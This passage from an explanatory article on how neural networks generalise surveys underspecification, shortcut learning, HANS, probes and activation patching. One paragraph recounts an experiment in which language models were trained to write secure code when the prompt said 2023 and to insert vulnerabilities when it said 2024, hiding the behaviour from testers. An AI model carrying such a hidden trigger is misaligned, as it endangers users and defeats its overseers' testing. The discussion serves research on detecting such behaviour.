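# How Neural Networks Generalise: The Study of Their Mechanisms, Representations and Goals

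## What does it mean for a network to generalise, and why look inside it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. Developers design a training process that sets the parameters, rather than setting them by hand, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network generalises when it gives good outputs on inputs that were not in its training data. Research on generalisation tries to find out which rule a network has learned, why training led to that rule, and what the network will do with inputs unlike any it was trained on.

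### Training and testing

Training starts from parameters that are at least partly random and from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on a batch of examples. It makes all those changes at once, takes the next batch and repeats. In symbols, the aim is a function $f$ with a low risk

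$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

which is the average loss $\ell$ over pairs of an input $X$ and a correct output $Y$ from some source $P$. Since the training set is a finite sample from $P$, a network could reach a very low loss by memorising it. Researchers therefore hold some examples back and measure accuracy on those.

A held-out test of this kind measures in-distribution generalisation, which is performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is performance on examples from a systematically different source, such as photographs from a different make of camera or sentences whose grammar was rare in training. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that the training objective, by definition, does not directly constrain OOD performance, because the loss is computed from in-distribution data alone.

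An experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much room this leaves. They took BERT, an early language model, and trained it further 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same data and the same starting weights for BERT itself, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On held-out examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with chance at 50%. A model that labelled a pair "follows" whenever the two sentences shared their words would score 0%.

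Misleading data causes some failures of generalisation. A network for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious ones, because the ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images. But misleading data should mislead every training run in the same way, and here identically trained networks behaved differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these two kinds of failure and reports the second in every application tested, from image recognition to predictions from health records. Changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed left held-out accuracy unchanged but altered behaviour under shifted conditions. The paper calls this underspecification (underdetermination in the philosophy of science), meaning that several rules fit the training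 data equally well but disagree on other inputs.

### A puzzle with brackets

Sentences are messy, and one can always suspect that a bit more data would have settled the matter. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, use a task where it provably would not. The input is a string of brackets and the output is "accept" or "reject". Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the number of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. There are two candidate rules:

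- Equal-count accepts a string if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Nested accepts it if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before it has opened.

| String | Equal-count | Nested | Does training contain this kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | yes |
| `(()` | reject | reject | yes |
| `))((` | accept | reject | no |
| `())(` | accept | reject | no |

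If the training set contains only strings on which the two rules agree, a network that has learned either rule gets everything right, both on the training set and on any held-out set from the same source. Adding more such strings does not help distinguish the rules. The rules disagree on many other strings. Among strings with $k$ opening and $k$ closing brackets, exactly one in $k+1$ is properly nested, so at length 20 the rules give opposite answers on ten out of every eleven equal-count strings.

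Testing the network on `))((` can distinguish Equal-count from Nested, but it can't establish that the network learned Nested, because other rules fit too. For example, the rule "accept if the counts are equal, unless the first bracket is a closing one" gets every training string right and rejects `))((`, as Nested does, but it accepts `())(`. A further test would rule this one out, but another rule would still fit the results. Nothing in the data makes Nested the correct answer, either. It is correct only if the designer had nesting in mind. When Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks on this task, the networks did not all learn the same rule.

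### The parts of a transformer

Those networks were transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In the bracket task, each bracket is a token, and two extra tokens mark the start and end of the input. The transformer then converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.

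From there on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer turns the stream $h$ into

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

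The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information between positions. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens available to it (in most language models, the token itself and those before it) and brings over a weighted mixture of their information. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. The network then converts the final vector at some position into an output. For a language model, this is a set of probabilities for the next token, and in the bracket task it is the verdict at the end token.

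We can use these parts to sketch how a transformer might compute each rule. For Equal-count, one layer is enough in principle. A head at the end token attends equally to all the brackets and averages their values, +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. The average is zero exactly when the counts match, so the MLP can produce the answer by checking whether it is zero. Nested needs a check at every position. In the first layer, a head at each bracket could average over that bracket and everything before it, and the MLP could flag any position where the balance is negative. A head in the second layer could then collect the flags at the end token. The two rules therefore need visibly different mechanisms, even though they give the same answers on all the training data.

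### Features, circuits and superposition

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that later computation can use. The running balance of brackets in the sketch above would be an example.

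A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers have not settled on a strict definition of a feature. In a classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though gender had its own direction. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the two-layer nesting check. Real language models contain a well-known circuit built around induction heads. If "Ada Quill" has appeared earlier in a text and "Ada" appears again, one head has already marked "Quill" as the token that followed "Ada", and a second head finds that mark and raises the probability of "Quill".

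In language models, a feature rarely seems to have a neuron (a single unit of the network) to itself, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them.

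Superposition causes few errors as long as features that interfere with each other are rarely active together. For example, five features can be represented by directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its two neighbours each give a false reading of about 0.31 and the other two give negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negatives to zero leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each reduces the other's reading to about 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads about 0.62. The same correction then removes both active features and leaves only feature 2.

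Researchers have established that networks can do this, at least in toy models. It is less certain that superposition explains why single neurons in large language models respond to several things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond this way even when the network has enough of them to give each feature its own. The hypothesis has nonetheless shaped tools such as the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For example, an SAE might rewrite the activations at the word "Paris" as a strong "French city" feature plus a weaker "capital" feature. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models in this way, though Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal role.

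### What outputs leave open

Equally accurate networks can differ inside even on very simple tasks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks (an older design that processes its input one step at a time) to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones has so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The team then looked for the smallest set of units in each network that carried the answer. They replaced the activations of a set of units with those from a different input and checked whether the output followed the replacement more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

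He and colleagues also constructed a pair of systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match exactly for every input at a fixed delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. But recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

These results show that networks can behave the same way through different mechanisms, but not that the difference matters, since two circuits that compute the same function give the same output on every input. Showing that it matters requires cases like the BERT runs, where the networks that generalised well differed internally from those that generalised badly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs that did relatively well on the hard sentences used syntax, while the ones that failed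 worked much like a bag of words, a method that ignores word order.

A behavioural test exposed the BERT models, and better tests could expose other networks when someone already suspects the rival rule. Testing also takes far less effort than examining a network's internals. But tests can miss rival rules that nobody has thought of. Hubinger and colleagues, in a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all give the year as 2023 sees a safe model, however many prompts they try. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general argument that if two hypotheses about a model predict the same actions in every tested situation, a record of inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. A record that includes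 internal activations may distinguish them if they imply different internal computations.

Once training is over, the parameters fix what the network will output for every possible input, including those nobody will ever try. Testing covers only a small sample of these outputs, whereas the mechanism produces all of them. Sharkey and colleagues therefore count the ability to predict a network's behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", as one sign of understanding it. Someone who found that a bracket network checks nesting by flagging every position where the balance goes negative could predict, before running the network, that it will reject `))((`. The prediction assumes that the check works on unfamiliar strings as it does on familiar ones, and only experiments can show how often that assumption holds.

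## What separates a learned concept from a surface regularity?

Suppose researchers find a quantity inside a bracket network that equals the running balance of brackets on every training string. It could still be a by-product that plays no part in the verdict, or a different quantity that matches the balance only on short strings. To say that the network has learned the concept of a running balance is to claim more than a match, and the claim comes down to three conditions:

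- The same internal quantity tracks the balance when the surface changes, for example when strings get longer or their brackets come in an unfamiliar order.
- Its relations to other variables carry over. An opening bracket moves it one step up and a closing bracket one step down.
- The network uses it. If an experimenter changes the quantity from inside, the verdict changes as it would for a string that really had that balance.

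A surface regularity is a statistical link between inputs and outputs that holds in the training data but breaks when the underlying structure changes. One example is the rule that strings starting with a closing bracket get rejected.

Researchers have modelled concepts as definitions, lists of attributes, prototypes and sets of remembered examples, as *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) notes. A network could meet the conditions with any of these.

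### Correspondence and exploitation

Philosophers of mind have a version of the second and third conditions. On a structural-correspondence account, an internal structure represents an external one partly because it mirrors it: there is a map $\varphi$ from internal states to external things such that, at least roughly,

$$R(a,b) \iff S(\varphi(a),\varphi(b)),$$

where $R$ is a relation among the internal states and $S$ a relation among the things. The usual example is the rat hippocampus, where each "place cell" fires in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings.

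Mirroring on its own is cheap. Take any seven distinct activation patterns and name them after the days of the week. Some relation among the patterns holds exactly when one day follows another, because we can define that relation by listing the pairs. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, therefore argues that a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he splits exploitation into two parts:

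- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the internal relation. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their hues might happen to line up with something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to hue.
- **Success relevance.** The match must help explain why the system does well at its task. Distances in a frog's neural activity might mirror distances among asteroids, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies.

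For language models, the second part is harder to establish. In one experiment that Williams discusses, the similarities among a model's activations for colour words roughly mirrored the similarities among the colours. But people also write about similar colours in similar ways, so the model may be exploiting a match between its activations and word statistics, and the match to colour may be a side effect.

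Whether an answer counts as a mistake also depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has written about it yet. An existing model would still answer "Warsaw", which is wrong if its task is to name the capital but right if its task is to continue text as people would. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Next-token prediction rewards likely text whether or not it is true, whereas later training on human ratings can reward answers for what they mean.

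Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own sort of mechanism:

1. Conceptual understanding: one feature unifies many appearances of the same thing.
2. State-of-the-world understanding: the model links features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
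3. Principled understanding: a compact circuit replaces a store of separate facts.

One example of a learned concept is a feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature was sensitive, responding to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It was also specific, since only the bridge produced its strongest activations. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can control the output at a strength that never occurs naturally, but leaves open how much it affects the output at ordinary strength.

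Beckmann and Queloz also hold that the higher mechanisms coexist with crude heuristics in the same model. If so, researchers have to ask which mechanism handles a given task, because the question "does this model have concepts?" is badly posed.

### Shortcut learning

Researchers call a surface regularity a shortcut when a network uses it instead of the rule its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network had learned to sort by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement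 but dropped to guessing when the shapes moved.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that work in-distribution and fail out-of-distribution. They describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

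A shortcut is not a failure to generalise. The star network generalised position perfectly well, though its designers wanted it to generalise shape.

### A worked case: HANS

The hundred BERT runs described earlier gave different results on sentence pairs from a test called HANS. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise implied the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and did not in 261. A network that always predicts implication for these pairs is therefore right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a second crude rule based on negation can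 classify those correctly.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS from cases where this heuristic and two narrower ones give the wrong answer and cases where they give the right one. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, choosing vocabulary that made each sentence plausible so that a model couldn't use plausibility to guess the answer. BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its scores on HANS, where chance is 50%, were as follows.

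| Heuristic: a premise implies... | Example where it fails | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

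Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% accuracy. They did equally well whichever answer was correct, so the heuristics probably don't explain their errors. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT did well on other tests that required matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that it had information about grammatical subjects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MNLI did too little to make BERT apply that information to inference. In terms of the conditions above, BERT may have represented the variable without using it for this task.

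They then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and BERT's score rose to nearly 100%. BERT might have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. On pairs such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" / "The senator saw the actor", BERT's score rose from 1% to 93%, even though it hadn't trained on that template. But on valid passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors", its score fell from 100% to 0%. In all the passive pairs added to the training data, the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, and BERT had apparently swapped its earlier surface regularity for a new one, that a passive premise means "does not follow".

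### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Small models still fail HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, trained in the standard way, scores about 10% on the word-overlap cases where the hypothesis does not follow. Training it to discount shortcuts found by an automatic search raised the score to 54%, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses HANS to diagnose larger models, from the LLaMA and Qwen families, after fine-tuning. But HANS has been public since 2019, so it may be in the training data of recent language models.

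Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deal with this problem directly. They tested eight language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on inference problems from which they had deleted, for example, every noun. Human readers often can't label what remains. For each model they computed the share of above-chance performance that survives,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

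where $s$ is the score with and without the perturbation and $c$ is chance. With three labels, a model that drops from 90% to 70% keeps about 65%. Here a high score is a bad sign, since it means that the model didn't need the nouns.

Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a benchmark of hypotheses that people wrote to fool strong models. Scale made little difference on MNLI, where the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70%. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both benchmarks, but it was tested on just 400 items per task.

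Two obvious explanations for the MNLI result are that the models memorised the benchmark or that the remaining words indicate the answer. For example, hypotheses containing "not" are often labelled "contradiction". To separate these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new problems from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some problems were written in MNLI's style and others without its best-known cues. When nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style problems (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When function words such as "not" were deleted instead, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free problems. Memorisation can't explain these differences, because the problems were new.

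On intact cue-free problems, the same models scored 93–98%, so they could draw the inference without the cues, although they also exploited the cues when they were present. These results call for some caution because a single volunteer checked most of the new problems and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. Still, they differ greatly from BERT's 4% and fit Beckmann and Queloz's view that better and cruder mechanisms coexist. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar but milder dependence, with models doing worse on inferences from metaphors when the premise and hypothesis shared less wording. That is only a correlation, and those sentences also tended to be longer.

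### What behavioural tests can and cannot establish

Each kind of test excludes some explanations of a success.

| Test | What success excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the same source | Recall of individual training examples | Any shortcut that the source itself contains |
| Perturbed inputs with the same correct answer | Dependence on whatever the tester changed | Dependence on cues that survived the change |
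| Counterfactual pairs, where a small edit reverses the answer | Any rule that ignores the edit | Other rules that respond to the edit |
| New combinations of familiar parts | Storage of each combination | Rules that work only for the kinds of combination tested |
| Contamination checks or newly written items | Recall of the test items | Shortcuts that old and new items share |

Tests for benchmark contamination can mislead. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word of a test item and asked a model to fill it in, assuming that a correct guess would show memory of the item. The model guessed correctly in 43–70% of sentence-pair items, but many of the hidden words also appeared in the other sentence of the pair. Excluding those cases lowered the rate to 23–35%. They also searched public training data for exact 13-word matches. Premises from the first round of ANLI appeared 72% of the time, against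 21% for MNLI, because ANLI borrows passages from Wikipedia. Longer hypotheses from either benchmark rarely appeared (1–4%), and models were no more robust on items whose text was in the data. These results are evidence against memorisation as the main cause, but exact matching misses paraphrases, so they don't show that the models never saw the benchmarks.

A high score does not establish how a model got its answers, even when nobody can find a shortcut. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance when the passages were removed. The questions alone did not reveal the answers. The models had most likely learned the biology during training, in which case we cannot tell much from a high score about whether they can read evidence.

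Failure is just as ambiguous. When the nouns were deleted from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of the items the same label. It kept only 22% of its performance on raw accuracy, but 49% after correcting for its preference for one label. Much of the apparent loss was therefore a shift in how it answered rather than a loss of information. Similarly, a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan made illegal turns, which had suggested that its internal map was incoherent. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that the map was accurate but the model sometimes misread it.

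### Tracing an answer back to the training data

Training-data attribution is a further source of evidence. Searching for copies shows what was in the training data, but not whether it mattered to a given answer. Attribution tries to estimate that effect. The direct way would be to remove a document, retrain and compare, which is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions approximate the result with calculus. If training gave document $z$ slightly more weight, the loss on an answer $q$ would change at the rate

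$$I(z,q) = -\nabla\ell(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z),$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large negative value means that the document made the answer more likely.

Suppose a model correctly answers "What is 15% of 240?" If the most influential documents contain that sum, the model probably recalled it. If they contain calculations of percentages of other amounts, and the same documents rank highly for many percentage questions, that suggests the model learned a procedure. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the formula describes small changes around the trained parameters, and researchers also have to approximate $H$ for large networks. A document can also be influential because of its format or vocabulary, and a list of documents doesn't show what computation the model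 learned from them.

### Does "concept" add anything?

The sceptic's case starts from parsimony. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, to argue that we shouldn't credit a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. They describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

A deeper objection is that a concept is only a regularity that holds more widely. Recognising cows by the grass around them fails for a cow on a beach, but recognising them by shape also fails when the object is a realistic model cow. On this view, crediting a network with a concept just means that nobody has found where its rule fails. The neuroscientist John Krakauer, to whom Shea (2022) replies, similarly objects to positing representations where behaviour doesn't seem to require them.

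The two hypotheses predict different behaviour under distribution shift. Moving the shapes will ruin the star network's accuracy if it uses position, but not if it uses shape. They also predict different patterns of success. A network that relies on one variable across many surface forms should handle all of those forms, and disrupting the variable should make it fail on all of them. A network that relies on a collection of separate regularities should perform unevenly, as BERT did when it scored 39% on one kind of word-overlap pair and 0% on another.

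I think the reply works, but only if people name the variable and the shift in advance. Otherwise they can answer every failure by saying the network had a slightly narrower concept, and the sceptic is right that the word "concept" explains nothing. For the bracket networks, they would have to name the running balance and predict the verdicts on strings of a hundred brackets before testing the networks on any of those strings.

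## How can one show that a network represents something and uses it?

To show that a bracket network has learned a running balance, researchers first read its activations to find a quantity that tracks the balance. They then change that quantity and run the rest of the network to test whether the verdict depends on it.

### Reading a variable out

The standard reading tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. Suppose the variable is a word's part of speech. Training a linear probe for it takes three steps:

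1. Run the language model over sentences whose words linguists have already labelled, and save the activation vector $h_i$ at one layer for each word.
2. Train a classifier on those vectors. A linear probe gives each label a score that is a weighted sum of the activations, and turns the scores into probabilities: $\hat{y}_i = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b)$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. The language model itself stays fixed.
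3. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that it was not trained on.

Training a linear probe for a yes-or-no variable produces a direction in activation space and a threshold along it. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build what Barez and colleagues call a rich catalogue of information present in activations.

A high probe score shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the labels. It doesn't show that the network computes the labels, because the probe may have learned to compute them itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" just by recognising the word, without relying on any grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve the whole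 input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears, and train a new probe of the same design on those labels. The language model can't have learned the random labels, so the new probe has to memorise which word goes with which. They then define

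$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of 10 points. Its 95% is weak evidence about what the language model represents, since a probe of this design can reach 85% by memorising. A probe that scores 94% and 50% would be better evidence, despite its lower accuracy on real labels.

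Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on real labels (97.2%) and raised selectivity to 16.6. The 1,000-unit probe also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it combined the final "s" with the signs of a proper noun.

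They also compared ELMo with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. A linear probe was about as accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on the untrained network (96.3%), but its selectivity was higher on ELMo's layer (31.4 against 20.6). Word identity was harder to exploit in ELMo's second layer, so the probe must have relied more on something that ELMo had learned from context.

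Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real words can change their part of speech, whereas in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb. This makes the random task unlike language and favours a probe that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although other experiments in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart does help, so low selectivity may reflect the representation as well as the probe.

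One alternative is to penalise the probe for its complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits it takes to send someone the labels when they already have the activations. This includes the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorising the labels increases the description length, because the probe needs a separate entry for each word.

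Random word labels also control for only one shortcut, and a probe may have others. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether an activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

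### Transfer across formats and languages

If a probe has found a variable rather than a feature of the wording, it should keep working when the wording changes. To test this, researchers train a probe on one kind of text, freeze it and apply it to another kind. For example, they might train a probe on English sentences such as "Paris is in France" to detect whether a statement is true, then apply it to French sentences or to questions followed by answers.

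If the probe scores 95% in English and 90% in French, the same direction separates true from false statements in both languages. If it scores 50% in French, but a new probe trained on French scores 95%, the French activations carry the information along a different direction, which counts against a single variable shared by the two languages. Without the second probe, we couldn't rule out that the French activations carried no such information.

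Successful transfer is not conclusive either. English and French share names, digits and many word stems, so languages with different scripts make a stricter test. A probe may also have found something that correlates with truth in every language. True statements tend to be more common in text than false ones, so a direction that represents familiarity would transfer well. Ruling this out requires testing the probe on statements that are false but familiar, or true but rare.

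The Golden Gate Bridge feature described earlier provides similar evidence, since it responded to the bridge in several languages. Researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, which had no labels for the bridge to memorise. But they chose and named the feature after looking at what activated it, so its behaviour on new inputs is better evidence than the examples that suggested the name. If the model uses this shared feature, changing it should also affect what the model writes in each of those languages.

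### Changing activations

A variable can be easy to read from a network that does not use it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary language model. The neuron takes the value −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender from it perfectly, but the model's outputs would not change. Real networks can contain less obvious cases. In the bracket study by Li and colleagues, a pattern that predicted the networks' behaviour did not cause it.

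To test whether a network uses what it represents, researchers make causal interventions, in which they change an internal activation or component and measure how the output changes. The crudest is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three common replacements: zero, the activation's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. Using zero can mislead, because later layers may never have received a zero from that component, and the unfamiliar value may itself disrupt the computation. An average can have the same problem. If a neuron is always −1 or +1, about equally often, its average is close to 0, a value it never takes.

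Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with those from another input. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate it on a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with the output they had saved from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the MLP in either of the next two layers also changed the answer. These early MLPs therefore carry enough information about the recording to decide the class. The experiment doesn't show which information that is, because each patch replaced the MLP's whole output.

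Patching each component of a large network requires a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If $f(x)$ is a component's activation on the original input, $f(\tilde{x})$ its activation on the other input and $M$ a measure of the output, then

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial f(x)} \cdot \big(f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\big).$$

This takes two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation, however many components there are. The formula is accurate only if the output changes in proportion to the activation, which often isn't true for large changes, so researchers mainly use the formula to choose which components to patch properly.

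Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of copying them from another run: $h' = h + \alpha v$. The direction $v$ may come from a probe, or from the difference between average activations on two kinds of text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, which trains a small set of directions whose coordinates have known meanings. An experimenter can set these coordinates to request a particular answer, and the model gave that answer in 94.8% of held-out cases.

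Steering shows that a direction can control the output, which may be enough for people who only want control. It is weaker evidence about how the network normally works. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues report directions in a pretrained language model that shift its answers to addition problems by a constant amount. Such a direction could exist even if the model's activations never move along it when the model adds normally.

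### Testing a proposed algorithm

The interventions so far test whether a component matters, while an interchange intervention tests whether it plays a particular role in a particular algorithm. The experimenter uses activation patching to move a value from one run into another, then compares the output with what the proposed algorithm would produce after the same swap.

One might hypothesise that a network adds three numbers by computing $(a+b)+c$, and that it stores $a+b$ at a certain place in its activations. Suppose the base input is (2, 3, 4), for which $a+b=5$ and the answer is 9, and the source input is (6, 1, 7), for which $a+b=7$ and the answer is 14. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activations at that place from the source run into the base run should make the network answer $7+4=11$, whereas other hypotheses predict other answers.

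| What the patched place holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 |
| $a+b$ | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| $b+c$ | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| $a$ alone | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| $c$ alone | 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 |
| The final answer | 14 |

A network that computes $(a+b)+c$ and one that computes $a+(b+c)$ give the same answer to every ordinary input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, but swapping internal activations between runs on different inputs can.

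The network would also output 11 if the patched place held $a$ and $b$ separately rather than their sum. The swap would then bring over 6 and 1, and the network would still compute $6+1+4=11$. To check, an experimenter can compare inputs with the same $a+b$, such as (6, 1, 4) and (2, 5, 4). If the place holds only the sum, its activations should be the same for both.

A single match could also be luck, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which network and algorithm agree:

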